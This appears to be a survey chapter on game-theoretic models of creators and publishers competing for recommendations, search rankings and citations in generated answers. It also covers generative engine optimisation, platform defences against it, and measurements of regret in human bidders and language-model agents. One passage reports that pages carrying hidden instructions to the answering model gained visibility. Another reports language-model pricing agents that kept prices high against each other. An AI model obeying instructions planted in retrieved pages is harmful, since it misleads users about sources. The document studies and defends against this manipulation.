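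### The experiments

In their first experiment, Yao and colleagues divided users into as many groups as there were creators, with half the users in one group. Each creator chose which group to serve. For small games, they computed the worst coarse correlated equilibrium exactly. They also ran 5,000 rounds with creators who used a version of Exp3 that picks a completely random item in a fixed share of rounds, called the exploration rate. The table gives the highest ratio among ten random games with five creators.

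| β | K | Theoretical bound | Worst equilibrium | Exp3 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.89 | 1.51 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Users mostly lost less with the learners than at the worst equilibrium, and both losses were well below the bound. With five creators and K = 5, the platform shows every user everything, so those rows don't measure how well it selects items.

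The second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Each creator picked from 500 randomly chosen films. A film's relevance to a user was 1 if her predicted rating was at least 4 out of 5, and 0 otherwise. The creators played 1,000 rounds with β = 0.1 and K = 5.

| Creators | Exploration rate 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
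| 100 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

With five creators, welfare was much higher at a moderate exploration rate than at either extreme. This is consistent with the theory, since creators who hardly explore may miss good films, and those who nearly always explore don't use what they have learned. Compared with the best arrangement, creators made too many dramas, the most popular genre, though the excess was smaller when they explored more.

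The theorem does not explain these good results. With 500 options and 1,000 rounds, Exp3's guarantee only limits average regret to about 2.5 times the largest possible difference in payoff, and average regret can never exceed that difference anyway. The ratios may also be too low, because Yao and colleagues could only approximate the best achievable welfare. With 100 creators, learning could improve little. Even nearly random choices gave users almost everything they could get, presumably because most users could find five films they liked among 100.

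The MovieLens experiment isn't good evidence for rewarding creators by engagement either. Yao and colleagues note that engagement and exposure are almost indistinguishable as rewards in their first experiment, where relevance is either 0 or 1, and relevance on MovieLens is also either 0 or 1.

### How much of the welfare is noise

The theorem suggests that showing more items protects users from the effects of competition, but some of this protection comes from how the model counts welfare. When β = 0.5, five irrelevant items still give a user welfare of 0.5 · ln 5 = 0.80, because one of them will probably suit her mood. She gets this welfare whatever creators publish, which brings the ratio closer to 1. With β = 1 and K = 10, this alone keeps the ratio below 1.43, and the smoothness argument only lowers the limit to 1.28. The argument lowers the limit much more when β = 0.1 and K = 5, from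 7.2 to 1.84.

The random amounts are also independent, even for items that are nearly identical. With β = 0.5, a user who sees five copies of a perfect video gets 1.80, compared with 1 from a single copy. A real user would hardly gain that much from four duplicates. Since competitors often copy each other, as the student contests showed, the model probably overstates the benefit of longer lists. Yao and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the ratio stays below 2 with other kinds of noise, but no proof.

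Engagement may also be a poor measure of how much users benefit, since people click on misleading headlines and keep watching videos they later regret. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) cites a model of clickbait in which recommending for engagement can lower users' welfare. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens when pay and welfare are related but not equal.

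Their proof gives a partial answer for the case where a creator always earns at least what users get from her item, and at most κ times as much. Step 3 still holds for her earnings, and in step 4 the total earnings are at most κW. The bound becomes 1 + κ/c, which is 2.26 when β = 0.1, K = 5 and κ = 1.5, so a moderate mismatch between earnings and user value can do only moderate damage. Exposure pay is so harmful in the two-audience example because κ is 1/δ there.

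### When the platform misjudges its users

A real platform has to estimate what users like from sparse and noisy ratings. It usually applies regularisation, which pulls each estimate towards zero so that a few odd ratings distort it less. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* examines how strong this pull should be when creators respond to the estimates.

Suppose a platform has nine films of one type and one of another, and a user's true tastes for the two types are 0.8 and 0.6. With a regularisation strength of 1 and no noise, the platform estimates 0.72 and 0.30. The second estimate shrinks more because only one rating supports it. If the films are fixed, the shrinkage does no harm because the platform still recommends the first type, which is worth 0.8 to the user. If creators can adapt, at least K of them end up making films that match the estimated tastes exactly. Such a film is worth 0.97 to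 the user, compared with 1 if the estimate had the right proportions. If the regularisation strength is 10, the matching film is worth 0.88.

So errors that don't affect a ranking can still affect what creators make. In simulations with MovieLens ratings, ten creators and K = 5, the best strength was 0.8 with fixed films and 0.2 when creators adapted, under all four reward rules tested. With ratings of Amazon videos, it fell from 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.3. There were a few exceptions. In one game with 50 creators, for example, the best strength stayed at 0.6 under engagement pay.

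These creators were not no-regret learners, and the paper gives no bound on the price of anarchy. Their rewards depended on estimated relevance and welfare on true relevance, so the equality behind the smoothness argument no longer holds.

### Entry fees and prizes

The creators' game also leaves out the cost of quality. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, consider creators who choose a quality between 0 and 1, face higher costs for higher quality, and compete for a limited pool of rewards. When rewards depend on rank and perfect quality costs more than the whole pool, equally skilled creators randomise over quality in equilibrium and make no profit on average. A newcomer with the same costs cannot expect a profit either, as long as her arrival does not increase the reward for any rank. Zhu and colleagues see this barrier to entry as useful because, if creators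 could keep joining, each one's share of the pool would shrink towards zero, and so would average quality.

They also study entry fees that the platform pays back as rewards. Suppose three creators compete, quality q costs q, and the top two get 0.5 each. The best of the three items then has an expected quality of 0.45. If the platform charges each creator 0.5 and pays rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the winner gets 1 after the fee and the others get nothing. The expected quality of the best item rises to 0.6, while average quality stays at 1/3. In this example, the fee only funds a larger first prize and doesn't keep any creator out.

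Fees can also drive creators away. When rewards were proportional to quality in a simulated market of 30 creators with different costs, a small fee improved measures that give more weight to the best items, but any fee reduced total quality.

Golrezaei and colleagues ask how a platform should best divide exposure among creators who earn a fixed amount each time it shows their item. The platform shows the item ranked k-th with probability p_k. Unless all these probabilities are equal, there is no equilibrium in which every creator sticks to one quality, but there is exactly one in which every creator draws quality at random from the same distribution.

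That equilibrium is easy to calculate when quality q takes effort q². Let h(x) be the expected exposure of a creator whose quality beats each rival's with probability x. The best rules give last place no exposure, so a creator who makes no effort has a payoff of zero, and every other quality she might choose must also have an average payoff of zero. Her effort therefore equals her expected exposure, which makes her quality at x equal to √h(x). If there are ten creators and the winner gets all the exposure, h(x) is x⁹, and average quality is the integral of x^4.5 from 0 to 1, or about 0.18.

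| Rule, ten creators | Average quality of what users see | Average quality of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Equal exposure for all but the last | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Golrezaei and colleagues prove that winner-takes-all is always best for what users see. For the average quality of all items, the second rule is best when each improvement costs more than the last, and winner-takes-all can then be arbitrarily bad. With 100 creators, the average is 0.02 under winner-takes-all and 0.10 under the second rule. If the platform cares about both measures, the best rule gives last place nothing and all the middle places the same exposure, and it may favour first place.

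Paying for exposure harmed users when there were two audiences, but it does not harm them in that way here. Everyone agrees on which item is best, so a creator cannot win a larger audience with something mediocre that offends nobody. But these results on fees and prizes describe Nash equilibria, and Zhu and colleagues leave open what creators who learn from limited feedback would do.

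## When publishers compete to be cited in generated answers

Some search systems, such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, write an answer and cite sources for it. They usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds documents that match the question and a language model writes the answer from them. A publisher gains exposure when the answer cites her page. Her edits can bring the page closer to the answer, but they can also change the answer itself.

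In the publishers' game, the information need is fixed while publishers change their documents. Dekel and colleagues replace this fixed need with a target that depends on the documents. They study better-response dynamics, so their results do not directly cover no-regret learners.

### The generative publishers' game

Publishers choose documents as before, and a user asks a question, x*. The system then does three things:

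1. It selects the k documents closest to the question, out of n.
2. It writes an answer, which is also a point: y(x) = w · (average of the k selected documents) + (1 − w) · z. Here z is the system's own belief about what the user wants, for instance from the language model's training, and w is the weight it gives to the documents.
3. It divides citations among the publishers according to how close their documents are to the answer.

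Publisher i's share of the citations, r_i(x), takes the place of her exposure, so her payoff is r_i(x) − λ_i · d(x_i, x_i^0). Users care whether the answer fits the question and whether the cited pages fit the answer:

users' welfare = γ · (1 − d(x*, y)) + (1 − γ) · Σ r_i · (1 − d(x_i, y))

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Distance is the squared distance divided by the number of dimensions. If w is 0 and z is exactly the question, this is the publishers' game again.

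An average is a crude approximation of a language model, which can ignore a page that its other sources contradict. The formal model also allows the system to cite documents it did not use for the answer.

### A target that moves with the documents

Suppose three publishers each have an initial document at 0.5, and λ = 1. The answer is the plain average of their documents (w = 1 and k = 3), and the closest document gets all the citations. Dekel and colleagues point out that a publisher can win by moving to the midpoint between her two rivals, because her document then equals the average of all three. The table starts from documents at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

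| Who moves | Documents | Answer | Who is cited | Payoff of the mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.6 | 2 | – |
| Publisher 1 | (0.65, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.65 | 1 | 0.978 |
| Publisher 2 | (0.65, 0.675, 0.7) | 0.675 | 2 | 0.969 |
| Publisher 3 | (0.65, 0.675, 0.6625) | 0.6625 | 3 | 0.974 |
| Publisher 1 | (0.669, 0.675, 0.6625) | 0.669 | 1 | 0.972 |

The editing can go on forever. Each edit takes the publisher who makes it from no citations to all of them, so even publishers who ignore gains of up to 0.75 would keep editing. But each edit is half the size of the last, and the documents converge to 2/3. Users would soon notice no change in the text, only in which publisher is cited.

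The game also has equilibria that these publishers never reach. If all three publish the same document and one then changes hers, the answer moves only a third of the way toward her new document. She ends up twice as far from the answer as her rivals and loses her citations. Any shared document is therefore an equilibrium, including the initial one at 0.5.

When the system averages every document and adds nothing of its own, publishers compete to be in the middle of the group, wherever the group is, and the question has no effect on this competition.

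### When the editing stops

Linear relative-relevance ranking, which guaranteed convergence in the publishers' game, has a counterpart here, which measures distances from the answer instead of the information need. Dekel and colleagues prove that if the system uses all n documents, this rule still gives a potential game, so better responses must end. With a slope of a, the potential is

φ(x) = −(1 − w) · a · Σ d(x_i, z) − [w · a · (n − 2) / (n(n − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j) − Σ λ_i · d(x_i, x_i^0)

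The three terms pull a publisher towards the system's belief, towards the other publishers, and back to her initial document. As w grows, the first pull weakens and the second strengthens.

Suppose three publishers have initial documents at 0, the question is at 1, the system's belief is correct (z = 1), λ is 0.5 and a is 1/3. At equilibrium they all publish the same document, x = (1 − w)a / ((1 − w)a + λ).

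| w | Each document | Answer | Relevance of the answer | Relevance of the citations | Publishers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, nobody edits, the citations match the answer perfectly, and the answer is useless.

The guarantee fails when the system leaves out any document. For every k below n, Dekel and colleagues show that some games have no potential under the linear rule, and they give a cycle of eight improving edits with three publishers and k = 2. The question and all the initial documents are at 0.5, and λ is 0.001. The cycle starts with the documents at (0, 0.2, 0.2), so the answer is 0.2. Publisher 2 moves in three steps from 0.2 to 0.8, which is equally far from the question. She gains because the answer moves to 0.5, away from publisher 1. Publisher 3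 then moves to 0.4, the answer rises to 0.6, and publisher 1 jumps from 0 to 1 to be closer to it. Three more edits return the documents to their positions at the start of the cycle. This game also has an equilibrium that the publishers don't reach, with all three documents exactly on the question.

Under winner-takes-all, there may be no equilibrium. One example has three publishers with k = 2, the question at 1, initial documents at 1, 0 and 0, and λ = 1. Publisher 1 stays at 1. The answer lies halfway between her document and the other selected one, so those two publishers split the citations and the third gets none. Publishers 2 and 3 compete for the second place, and they climb and retreat in the same cycle as publishers who compete for rankings.

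### Do unstable rules serve users better?

Dekel and colleagues simulated five publishers in two dimensions with λ = 0.5, drawing the question and the initial documents at random. They ran each setting 500 times, for up to 1,000 steps per run, using the same procedure as Madmon and colleagues.

Competition almost never settled under winner-takes-all. Under the linear rule and softmax with β = 1, it always settled when the system used all five documents, and it settled less often the fewer documents the system used. Yet winner-takes-all usually gave users more relevant answers and citations. The exception was that its answers were less relevant than those under the other two rules when the system drew them entirely from the documents. Winner-takes-all was always worst for publishers, and softmax was best.

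As in the small example, more weight on the documents led to less editing, less relevant answers and more relevant citations. Using more documents also made answers less relevant, except when the number rose from one to two.

The researchers then asked which combination of rule and k is best for a platform, depending on how much weight it gives to publishers, answers and citations. Winner-takes-all with few documents is best if publishers get little weight, and softmax with many documents is best if they get a lot. The linear rule is best when the weights are more even.

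These results weaken the case for choosing a rule because it is stable. The only rule with a stability guarantee requires the system to use every document, which a medical portal with a dozen sources could do but a web search engine could not. Selecting documents by their closeness to the question also keeps answers on topic when the system adds little of its own.

These results are weaker evidence that instability itself helps users. With β = 1, softmax gives the closest document at most 2.7 times the citation share of the furthest, so publishers have little reason to edit. The additional tests went only up to β = 2. In the 2023 simulations of ranking, softmax with β = 5 or 10 settled in every run and served users better than winner-takes-all. A steeper softmax that settles might also serve users better than winner-takes-all when publishers compete for citations.

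Publishers can also cycle when an equilibrium exists. When the answer is the average of all five documents, every simulated game has an equilibrium in which all the publishers choose the centre of the square. Each then earns at least 0.2 − 0.125 = 0.075, and any publisher who moves away loses all her citations. As in the ranking simulations, publishers who move in fixed steps almost always fail to reach this equilibrium.

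### Would no-regret publishers still converge?

The reasoning in this subsection is the author's own, based on the formulas of Dekel and colleagues. If the game is socially concave, the average documents of no-regret publishers are still certain to approach an equilibrium.

Take the linear rule with all n documents in use. The citation shares still add up to 1, so the sum of payoffs is concave, as before. To check whether payoffs are also convex in the rivals' documents, let each rival j shift her document by v_j, and let s be the sum of these shifts. In one dimension, the curvature of a publisher's relative relevance has the same sign as

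Σ v_j² − (2w/n) · s²

This is most likely to be negative when all the rivals shift by the same amount, in which case Σ v_j² = s²/(n − 1). Payoffs are therefore convex in the rivals' documents only if

w ≤ n / (2(n − 1))

The limit is 0.75 for three publishers and 0.625 for five, and it falls towards 0.5 as their number grows. Above it, the game is not socially concave. When a publisher's rivals all shift their content in the same direction, the generated answer shifts with them, and she loses citations if she stays put, whichever direction they choose. She therefore does worse against rivals who vary their content together than against rivals who always publish the average of that content.

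Convergence can survive this, because the potential is strictly concave and the game has exactly one equilibrium, x^e. Comparing each publisher's record with what she would have earned by always publishing her equilibrium document gives, for a common λ,

κ · (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_i d(x_i(t), x_i^e) ≤ Σ_i Reg_i(T)/T

with κ = λ − a · (2w(n − 1)/n − 1)

If κ is positive and average regret goes to zero, the documents themselves are close to the equilibrium in most rounds. The slope a is at most 1/n, so the term subtracted from λ is at most (n − 2)/n², which never exceeds 1/8. Any λ above 1/8 therefore makes κ positive, regardless of the number of publishers or the weight the system puts on their documents.

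When λ is smaller, convergence can fail. Suppose three publishers have initial documents at 0.5, with λ = 0.05, a = 1/3 and w = 1. The only equilibrium is for all of them to stay at 0.5. But suppose they alternate together, all publishing 0.5 in one round and 0.9 in the next. Each earns 0.3293 a round on average, while the best fixed document, at about 0.64, would have earned 0.3275. Nobody has any regret, yet the average document is 0.7. (The publishers would need some way of keeping in step, such as copying the same source.)

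Concave activation functions no longer guarantee social concavity either. Suppose the answer is the average of n documents, with n at least three, and all of a publisher's rivals publish the same document. Under any proportional rule, her share is at most 1/n, and it equals 1/n only if her document matches theirs. As the rivals' document varies, her share therefore peaks where it matches hers. Social concavity requires her share to be convex in her rivals' documents, and a convex function cannot have such a peak in the interior of its domain. With three publishers, g(t) = 2 − t and her document at 0.5, she gets 0.324 of the citations if both rivals are at 0 or both at 1, but 0.333 if both are at 0.5. A high enough λ might restore convergence here as well, but the argument above does not prove it.

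Neither argument covers a system that uses only some of the documents, because the publishers' payoffs can then jump, and payoffs that jump are not concave. Suppose the question is at 0.5, the system copies the closest document, and the two candidates are at 0.2 and 0.79. The answer is 0.79. If the second publisher edits her page to 0.81, the answer jumps to 0.2, and the payoffs jump with it.

### Rewriting pages for generative engines

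Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of editing pages so that generated answers cite them more or use more of their content. The term comes from a 2024 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews that paper's results along with 44 other studies. For each query, Aggarwal's team gave a language model the top five Google results and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share of the answer, adjusted for position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. The five shares add up to 100%, so the other pages lost what this one gained.

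Later tests were less encouraging. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting methods on product recommendations and questions, and measured how early the answer cited the page. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a significant improvement. For retail products, the best method moved a page up by 0.36 places on average, while putting the page first among the documents given to the model moved it up by 2.77.

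When more publishers used the same method, each gained less, and the gain approached zero when all ten used it. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) reports a similar decline. When 80% of competitors rewrote their pages, publishers who used a single fixed strategy were less visible than an unedited page had been when nobody rewrote. Unedited pages also lost visibility when rivals rewrote theirs, so a publisher may have to rewrite her own pages to limit her losses.

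These experiments start with pages the system has already selected. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put rewritten pages back into a collection of 171,003 documents and reran the whole search. On average, rewriting the main text reduced the share of pages cited in the answer from 50% to 47%. AutoGEO, which rewrites pages according to rules learned from what language models tend to use, had the worst result. Its pages were cited only 39% of the time because the long rewrites diluted the words people search for, and many pages no longer reached the language model.

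Part of this decline was inevitable because the researchers picked pages that had already made the final ten, so a rewrite could push them out but could not bring them in. The decline was also smaller when the search used embeddings instead of keywords. AutoGEO reduced the share of pages in the top 20 from 68% to 66% under embedding search, compared with a fall from 58% to 37% under keyword search. Still, the experiment shows that a page has to match the question before its match to the answer can matter, and that the same edit can improve its match to the answer while weakening its match to the question.

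### What happens to the answers

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoGEO, whose rewriting mostly left answers as good as before. On research questions answered by Gemini, it raised the rewritten page's visibility from 20.2 to 43.8 and the answers' insight score from 51.1 to 53.8. Pages with hidden instructions to the model also gained visibility, but the insight score fell to between 48.8 and 49.5. When Claude answered the same questions, however, AutoGEO lowered the score for faithfulness to sources from 96.5 to 85.0.

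Those pages were rewritten only once, whereas Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, had publishers use AutoGEO for five rounds while the platform updated its defences. On shopping queries, when the defence warned the model about suspicious pages, the quality of both documents and answers fell below its level without rewriting. Claims unsupported by the original pages accumulated from round to round.

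Their remedy comes from mechanism design, the study of rules that give people an incentive to serve a common aim. The platform compares the old and new versions of a page and gives credit for each fact that the old version supports and the new version makes easier to find, such as a pair of earphones' eight-hour battery life. Unsupported praise such as "industry-leading" earns no credit, and edits that match known GEO tricks count against the page. Pages with the best balance go first in the material given to the language model. Puerto and colleagues found that this position matters more than wording.

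Xu and colleagues report that the new rule kept publishers' visibility within five percentage points of its original level in all nine combinations of dataset and language model. Removing suspicious pages altogether cut visibility by about half on shopping queries with Gemini. Language models used as judges also scored the new rule highest, but only by small margins. It received 0.760 for documents, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 for the other defences, and 0.520 for answers, compared with 0.506 to 0.515.

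The paper's main measure is less convincing. It adds the percentage of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removes to the percentage change in their visibility from before the rewriting to after the defence. On shopping queries with Gemini, these are 14.4 and 2.2, for a total of 16.6. The same figures imply that rewriting had raised visibility by about 19% before the defence acted. Without the defence, the total would have been 0 + 19.4, which is higher. The measure therefore can't show that the defence is better than doing nothing, and the case for it depends on the small differences in quality.

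### What a citation is worth

In all these models, publishers want citations because citations bring visitors, but few users seem to click on them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults, who clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier. Neither figure shows how much of the loss the generated answers caused. Martinez finds no study in which a GEO technique had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether pages were found or what users did afterwards.

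In the generative publishers' game, a drop in the value of citations has the same effect on publishers' choices as a rise in λ. If a citation brings a tenth of the visitors it used to, λ is ten times as high. In the earlier example with w = 0.5, each document would move from 0.25 to 0.03, and the relevance of the answer would fall from 0.86 to 0.77. Publishers would have less reason either to manipulate their pages or to make them useful.

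A platform could compensate publishers for the lost visits. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) models a platform that shares its revenue from generated content with creators, who choose what to make and how much of it the platform's AI may use.

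## Do people and language models behave like regret minimisers?

The convergence theorem for concave activation functions and the welfare bound for paid creators both assume that average regret goes to zero. This is hard to test on real publishers because regret depends on documents that nobody published. To compute it, a researcher has to know what each round was worth to the publisher, which other documents she could have written, and how each would have ranked against her rivals' pages.

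| What the calculation needs | Search engine | Publisher | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exposure is worth to her, and what she gives up by editing | No | Roughly | No |
| The documents she could have written | No | Roughly | No |
| Her rivals' documents in each round | Yes | Yes, if she keeps copies | Partly, from web archives |
| How an unpublished document would have ranked | Yes | No | No |

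The search engine and the publisher would have to pool their data, and even then they might misread it. Nachimovsky and colleagues point out that strategic edits are hard to tell from ordinary ones. For example, a shop may rewrite its page because its prices have changed. A researcher who mistakes this for an attempt to rank higher may judge the shop a worse learner than it is.

Researchers have had more success with advertising auctions, where the rules are known, and with language models, which can play many rounds in a simulator.

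### Working out values from low regret

Advertisers bid for places next to search results and pay when someone clicks. The search engine knows every bid, so it can calculate what any other bid would have brought, but it doesn't know how much a click is worth to the advertiser. Economists usually estimate that value by assuming that the bids are in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that the advertiser has low regret, and look for the values of a click under which its bids would satisfy that assumption.

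Suppose an advertiser got 10 clicks for $20. A higher fixed bid would have brought 15 clicks for $40, and a lower one 6 clicks for $8. If she doesn't regret passing up the higher bid, the five extra clicks were worth at most $20 to her, so a click is worth at most $4. If she doesn't regret passing up the lower bid, the four clicks she would have lost were worth at least the $12 she would have saved, so a click is worth at least $3. If we allow her up to $2 of regret, a click could be worth anywhere from $2.50 to $4.40.

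In general, let P and C be her actual clicks and payments, and P(b) and C(b) what a fixed bid b would have brought. A value v per click is consistent with a regret of at most ε if, for every b,

v · (P(b) − P) − (C(b) − C) ≤ ε

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from nine advertisers on Bing who changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. For each ad, they found the value that minimised regret relative to the payoff of the best fixed bid. This minimum relative regret was practically zero for almost 30% of the ads and spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% for the rest. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on those remaining ads.

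This method can show that an advertiser has high regret but not that she has low regret. It picks the value that gives her the lowest regret, so her true regret may be higher.

### The auction experiment

Nisan and Noti avoided this problem by assigning the values themselves. They put 120 people into groups of five and ran one auction per second for 25 minutes, or 1,500 auctions per group. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Higher bids won better positions, and the chance of a click ranged from 2% in the worst position to 38% in the best. Players could change their bids at any time.

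Half of the groups used the generalised second-price rule (GSP), common in real ad auctions, under which a winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept her position. The others used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), under which bidding one's true value is always best. In each half, some groups knew their values and others had to work them out from their earnings.

In a VCG auction, a player who knew her value could have avoided all regret by bidding that value throughout. Yet players in every condition kept changing their bids, and did so more often as time went on. They did learn something, because their earnings in each minute moved closer to those of the best fixed bid for that minute. Nisan and Noti found that the shortfall had fallen to about 15% by the end.

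Over the last 750 auctions, players' regret was between 10% and 20% of what the best fixed bids would have earned, depending on the condition. Regret had levelled off by then, which isn't what no-regret learning predicts, but 25 minutes may be too short to tell.

The differences between players were much larger. Those with the highest value had regret below 6%, and those with the lowest had regret above 50%. Values were assigned at random, so character or education cannot explain this. Players with low values would have done best to accept a poor position, but they bid too much, perhaps because losing was frustrating. Their losses in coins were less dramatic, since a poor position earns little anyway. None of the 60 players in the GSP auctions had negative regret.

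Nisan and Noti then hid the values and tried to recover them from the bids. The errors below are root-mean-square errors relative to the true values.

| Auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Value with the smallest regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| GSP | Value with the smallest regret | 25.5% |
| GSP | Best reply to the distribution of rivals' bids | 28.9% |
| GSP | Equilibrium with the same prices as VCG | 30.6% |

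The regret method did at least as well as its competitors, although in the GSP auctions its advantage was statistically significant only over the last method. It was least accurate for the players with the most regret. In the VCG auctions, its error was about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest.

These estimates are weak evidence that people minimise regret. Only 13.3% of the GSP auctions fitted the equilibrium that the last method assumes, yet its estimates were not much worse, so a method can give usable estimates even when its assumption is false. The direct measurements of regret are better evidence, and they show that only some people come close to minimising it.

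The assumption can also be judged by how well it predicts behaviour. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) uses it to predict an agent's next choice, such as an advertiser's next bid.

### From bidders to publishers

A bidder has an easier problem than a publisher. She chooses a single number, changing it takes no effort, and she sees the result within a second. A publisher who edited her page once a day would need four years to play 1,500 rounds. If bidders still had a regret of 10% to 20% under these conditions, publishers would probably not have much less.

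A search engine could try to estimate a publisher's λ, the weight she puts on staying close to her initial document, in the way Nekipelov and colleagues estimate the value of a click. In the earlier three-round example with four possible documents, λ was 0.5 and the publisher's total regret was 0.159. Someone who knew everything except λ would estimate it at about 0.26, the value that gives the smallest regret, 0.144. This estimate is about half the true value, and it would make the publisher seem to have less regret than she had. A longer record would help, but a real search engine would also have to guess her initial document and the alternatives open to her.

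Publishers who can't rank highly without giving up what they want to say might behave like low-value bidders. Such a publisher may do best to accept a low position, and if she keeps trying to rank first, her regret will be high. But people who keep losing can also give up, as many students did in the 2017 competition.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users decided when to post again after receiving likes. The best-fitting model combined learning from rewards with habit. This supports the idea that publishers respond to feedback, but the study concerns when people post, not what they write. Responding to rewards also doesn't guarantee low regret, and habit may keep people doing what is no longer rewarded.

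### What happens when language models play

If language models write more of the web, their regret will matter as much as people's. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this regret directly. In each round, they gave a model such as GPT-4 the past losses of all its options, and it chose the probability of picking each one. The prompt contained no instruction to minimise regret.

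In most tests, the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whether the losses were random, followed a regular pattern, or came from a game the models played against each other. GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than standard no-regret algorithms. In 500-round tests with random losses, where GPT-4o saw only the total loss of each option, its regret grew roughly as T^0.85, while the standard algorithms' regret grew at rates between T^0.5 and T^0.7.

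GPT-4 did badly against an opponent that waited for it to choose between two options, then gave a loss of 10 to the one it favoured. A model that alternated between the options, giving each in turn an 80% probability, would lose an average of 8 a round. Sticking with either option would lose an average of 5, so the model's regret would grow by 3 a round. No-regret algorithms limit this regret by keeping the two probabilities nearly equal.

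These models are now old, and unlike publishers, they saw how every option would have turned out. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) studies the harder case in which a model sees only the result of its own choice. After training on such tasks, models with 7 billion parameters had about as little regret over 300 rounds as classical algorithms. But the average reward of each option never changed in these tasks, whereas a publisher's rewards can change when rivals edit their pages.

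A model can also have high external regret because it thinks ahead. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), language models set prices in a market where the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers. The models sometimes passed up a profitable price cut because they expected it to lower the rival's future prices. If both sellers keep the same high price and share the customers equally, each could have earned almost twice as much with a slightly lower fixed price, had the rival not reacted. Each seller's external regret therefore grows by nearly a full round's profit every round. The same problem arose in the earlier copycat example, where a choice that served a publisher well added to her external regret.

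Whether the models behaved like this depended on the set-up. Models given the full price history and asked for one price per round could keep prices high when they played each other, while those given a summary and asked for a distribution of prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. A finding from one set-up may therefore not hold for the same model in another.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats language models as agents that infer their opponents' strategies and learn to respond to them, rather than as regret minimisers. Under its assumptions, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation that would generally fail among players who consider only the current round.

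### Models trained to win rankings

*RLRF* trained small language models to compete for rankings. It used pairs of documents, one ranked first and one ranked last, and trained each model to prefer writing the first kind. Some pairs came from a single model's variations on one text ("static" training), and others from simulated competitions between copies of a model. The trained model played 50 games of 30 rounds against four untrained ones, so a win rate of 0.20 would be average. The table gives the win rates of the trained model and of the best untrained one.

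| Model and training | Rivals based on different models | Rivals based on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | 0.29 against 0.20 | 0.58 against 0.17 |
| Mistral, competitions | 0.60 against 0.11 | 0.75 against 0.10 |
| Gemma, competitions | 0.34 against 0.19 | 0.54 against 0.15 |
| Llama, competitions | 0.24 against 0.24 | 0.59 against 0.14 |
| Qwen, competitions | 0.33 against 0.18 | 0.49 against 0.16 |

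Training on competitions helped Mistral much more than static training did, which suggests that it learned something about its rivals as well as about the ranker. Some of what it learned carried over to other rankers. A Mistral model trained with the Contriever ranker won 50% of rounds under the E5 ranker. A model trained with E5 won only 28% under Contriever, which was not significantly more than the best untrained model won.

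The researchers did not measure regret, and a high win rate is weak evidence of low regret. A model that wins 60% of rounds has a regret of 0.3 wins per round if some fixed document would have won 90%, while one that wins only 11% has no regret if no fixed document would have done better. The trained models also finished training before the games began, so during play they could adapt only to the recent rankings in their prompts. Their advantage shrank by round 30 as their rivals improved.

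### Rewriting for a fixed ranker

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, studied what repeated rewriting does to content. They used 20 queries in each of six domains, with five to ten documents per query. In each of 20 rounds, the simulation did the following:

1. A language model ranked the documents for each query.
2. A statistical model picked the five features, out of 25, that best distinguished the top 10% of documents from the rest. The features included length, number of headings and use of statistics.
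3. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring these features closer to the winners' average.

In some rounds, a third model also rated each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. Gao and colleagues calculated the correlation between this score and closeness to the winners' features.

| Domain | Quality, start → end | Correlation, start → end |
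|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| Video games | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.13 → 0.06 |
| Books | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
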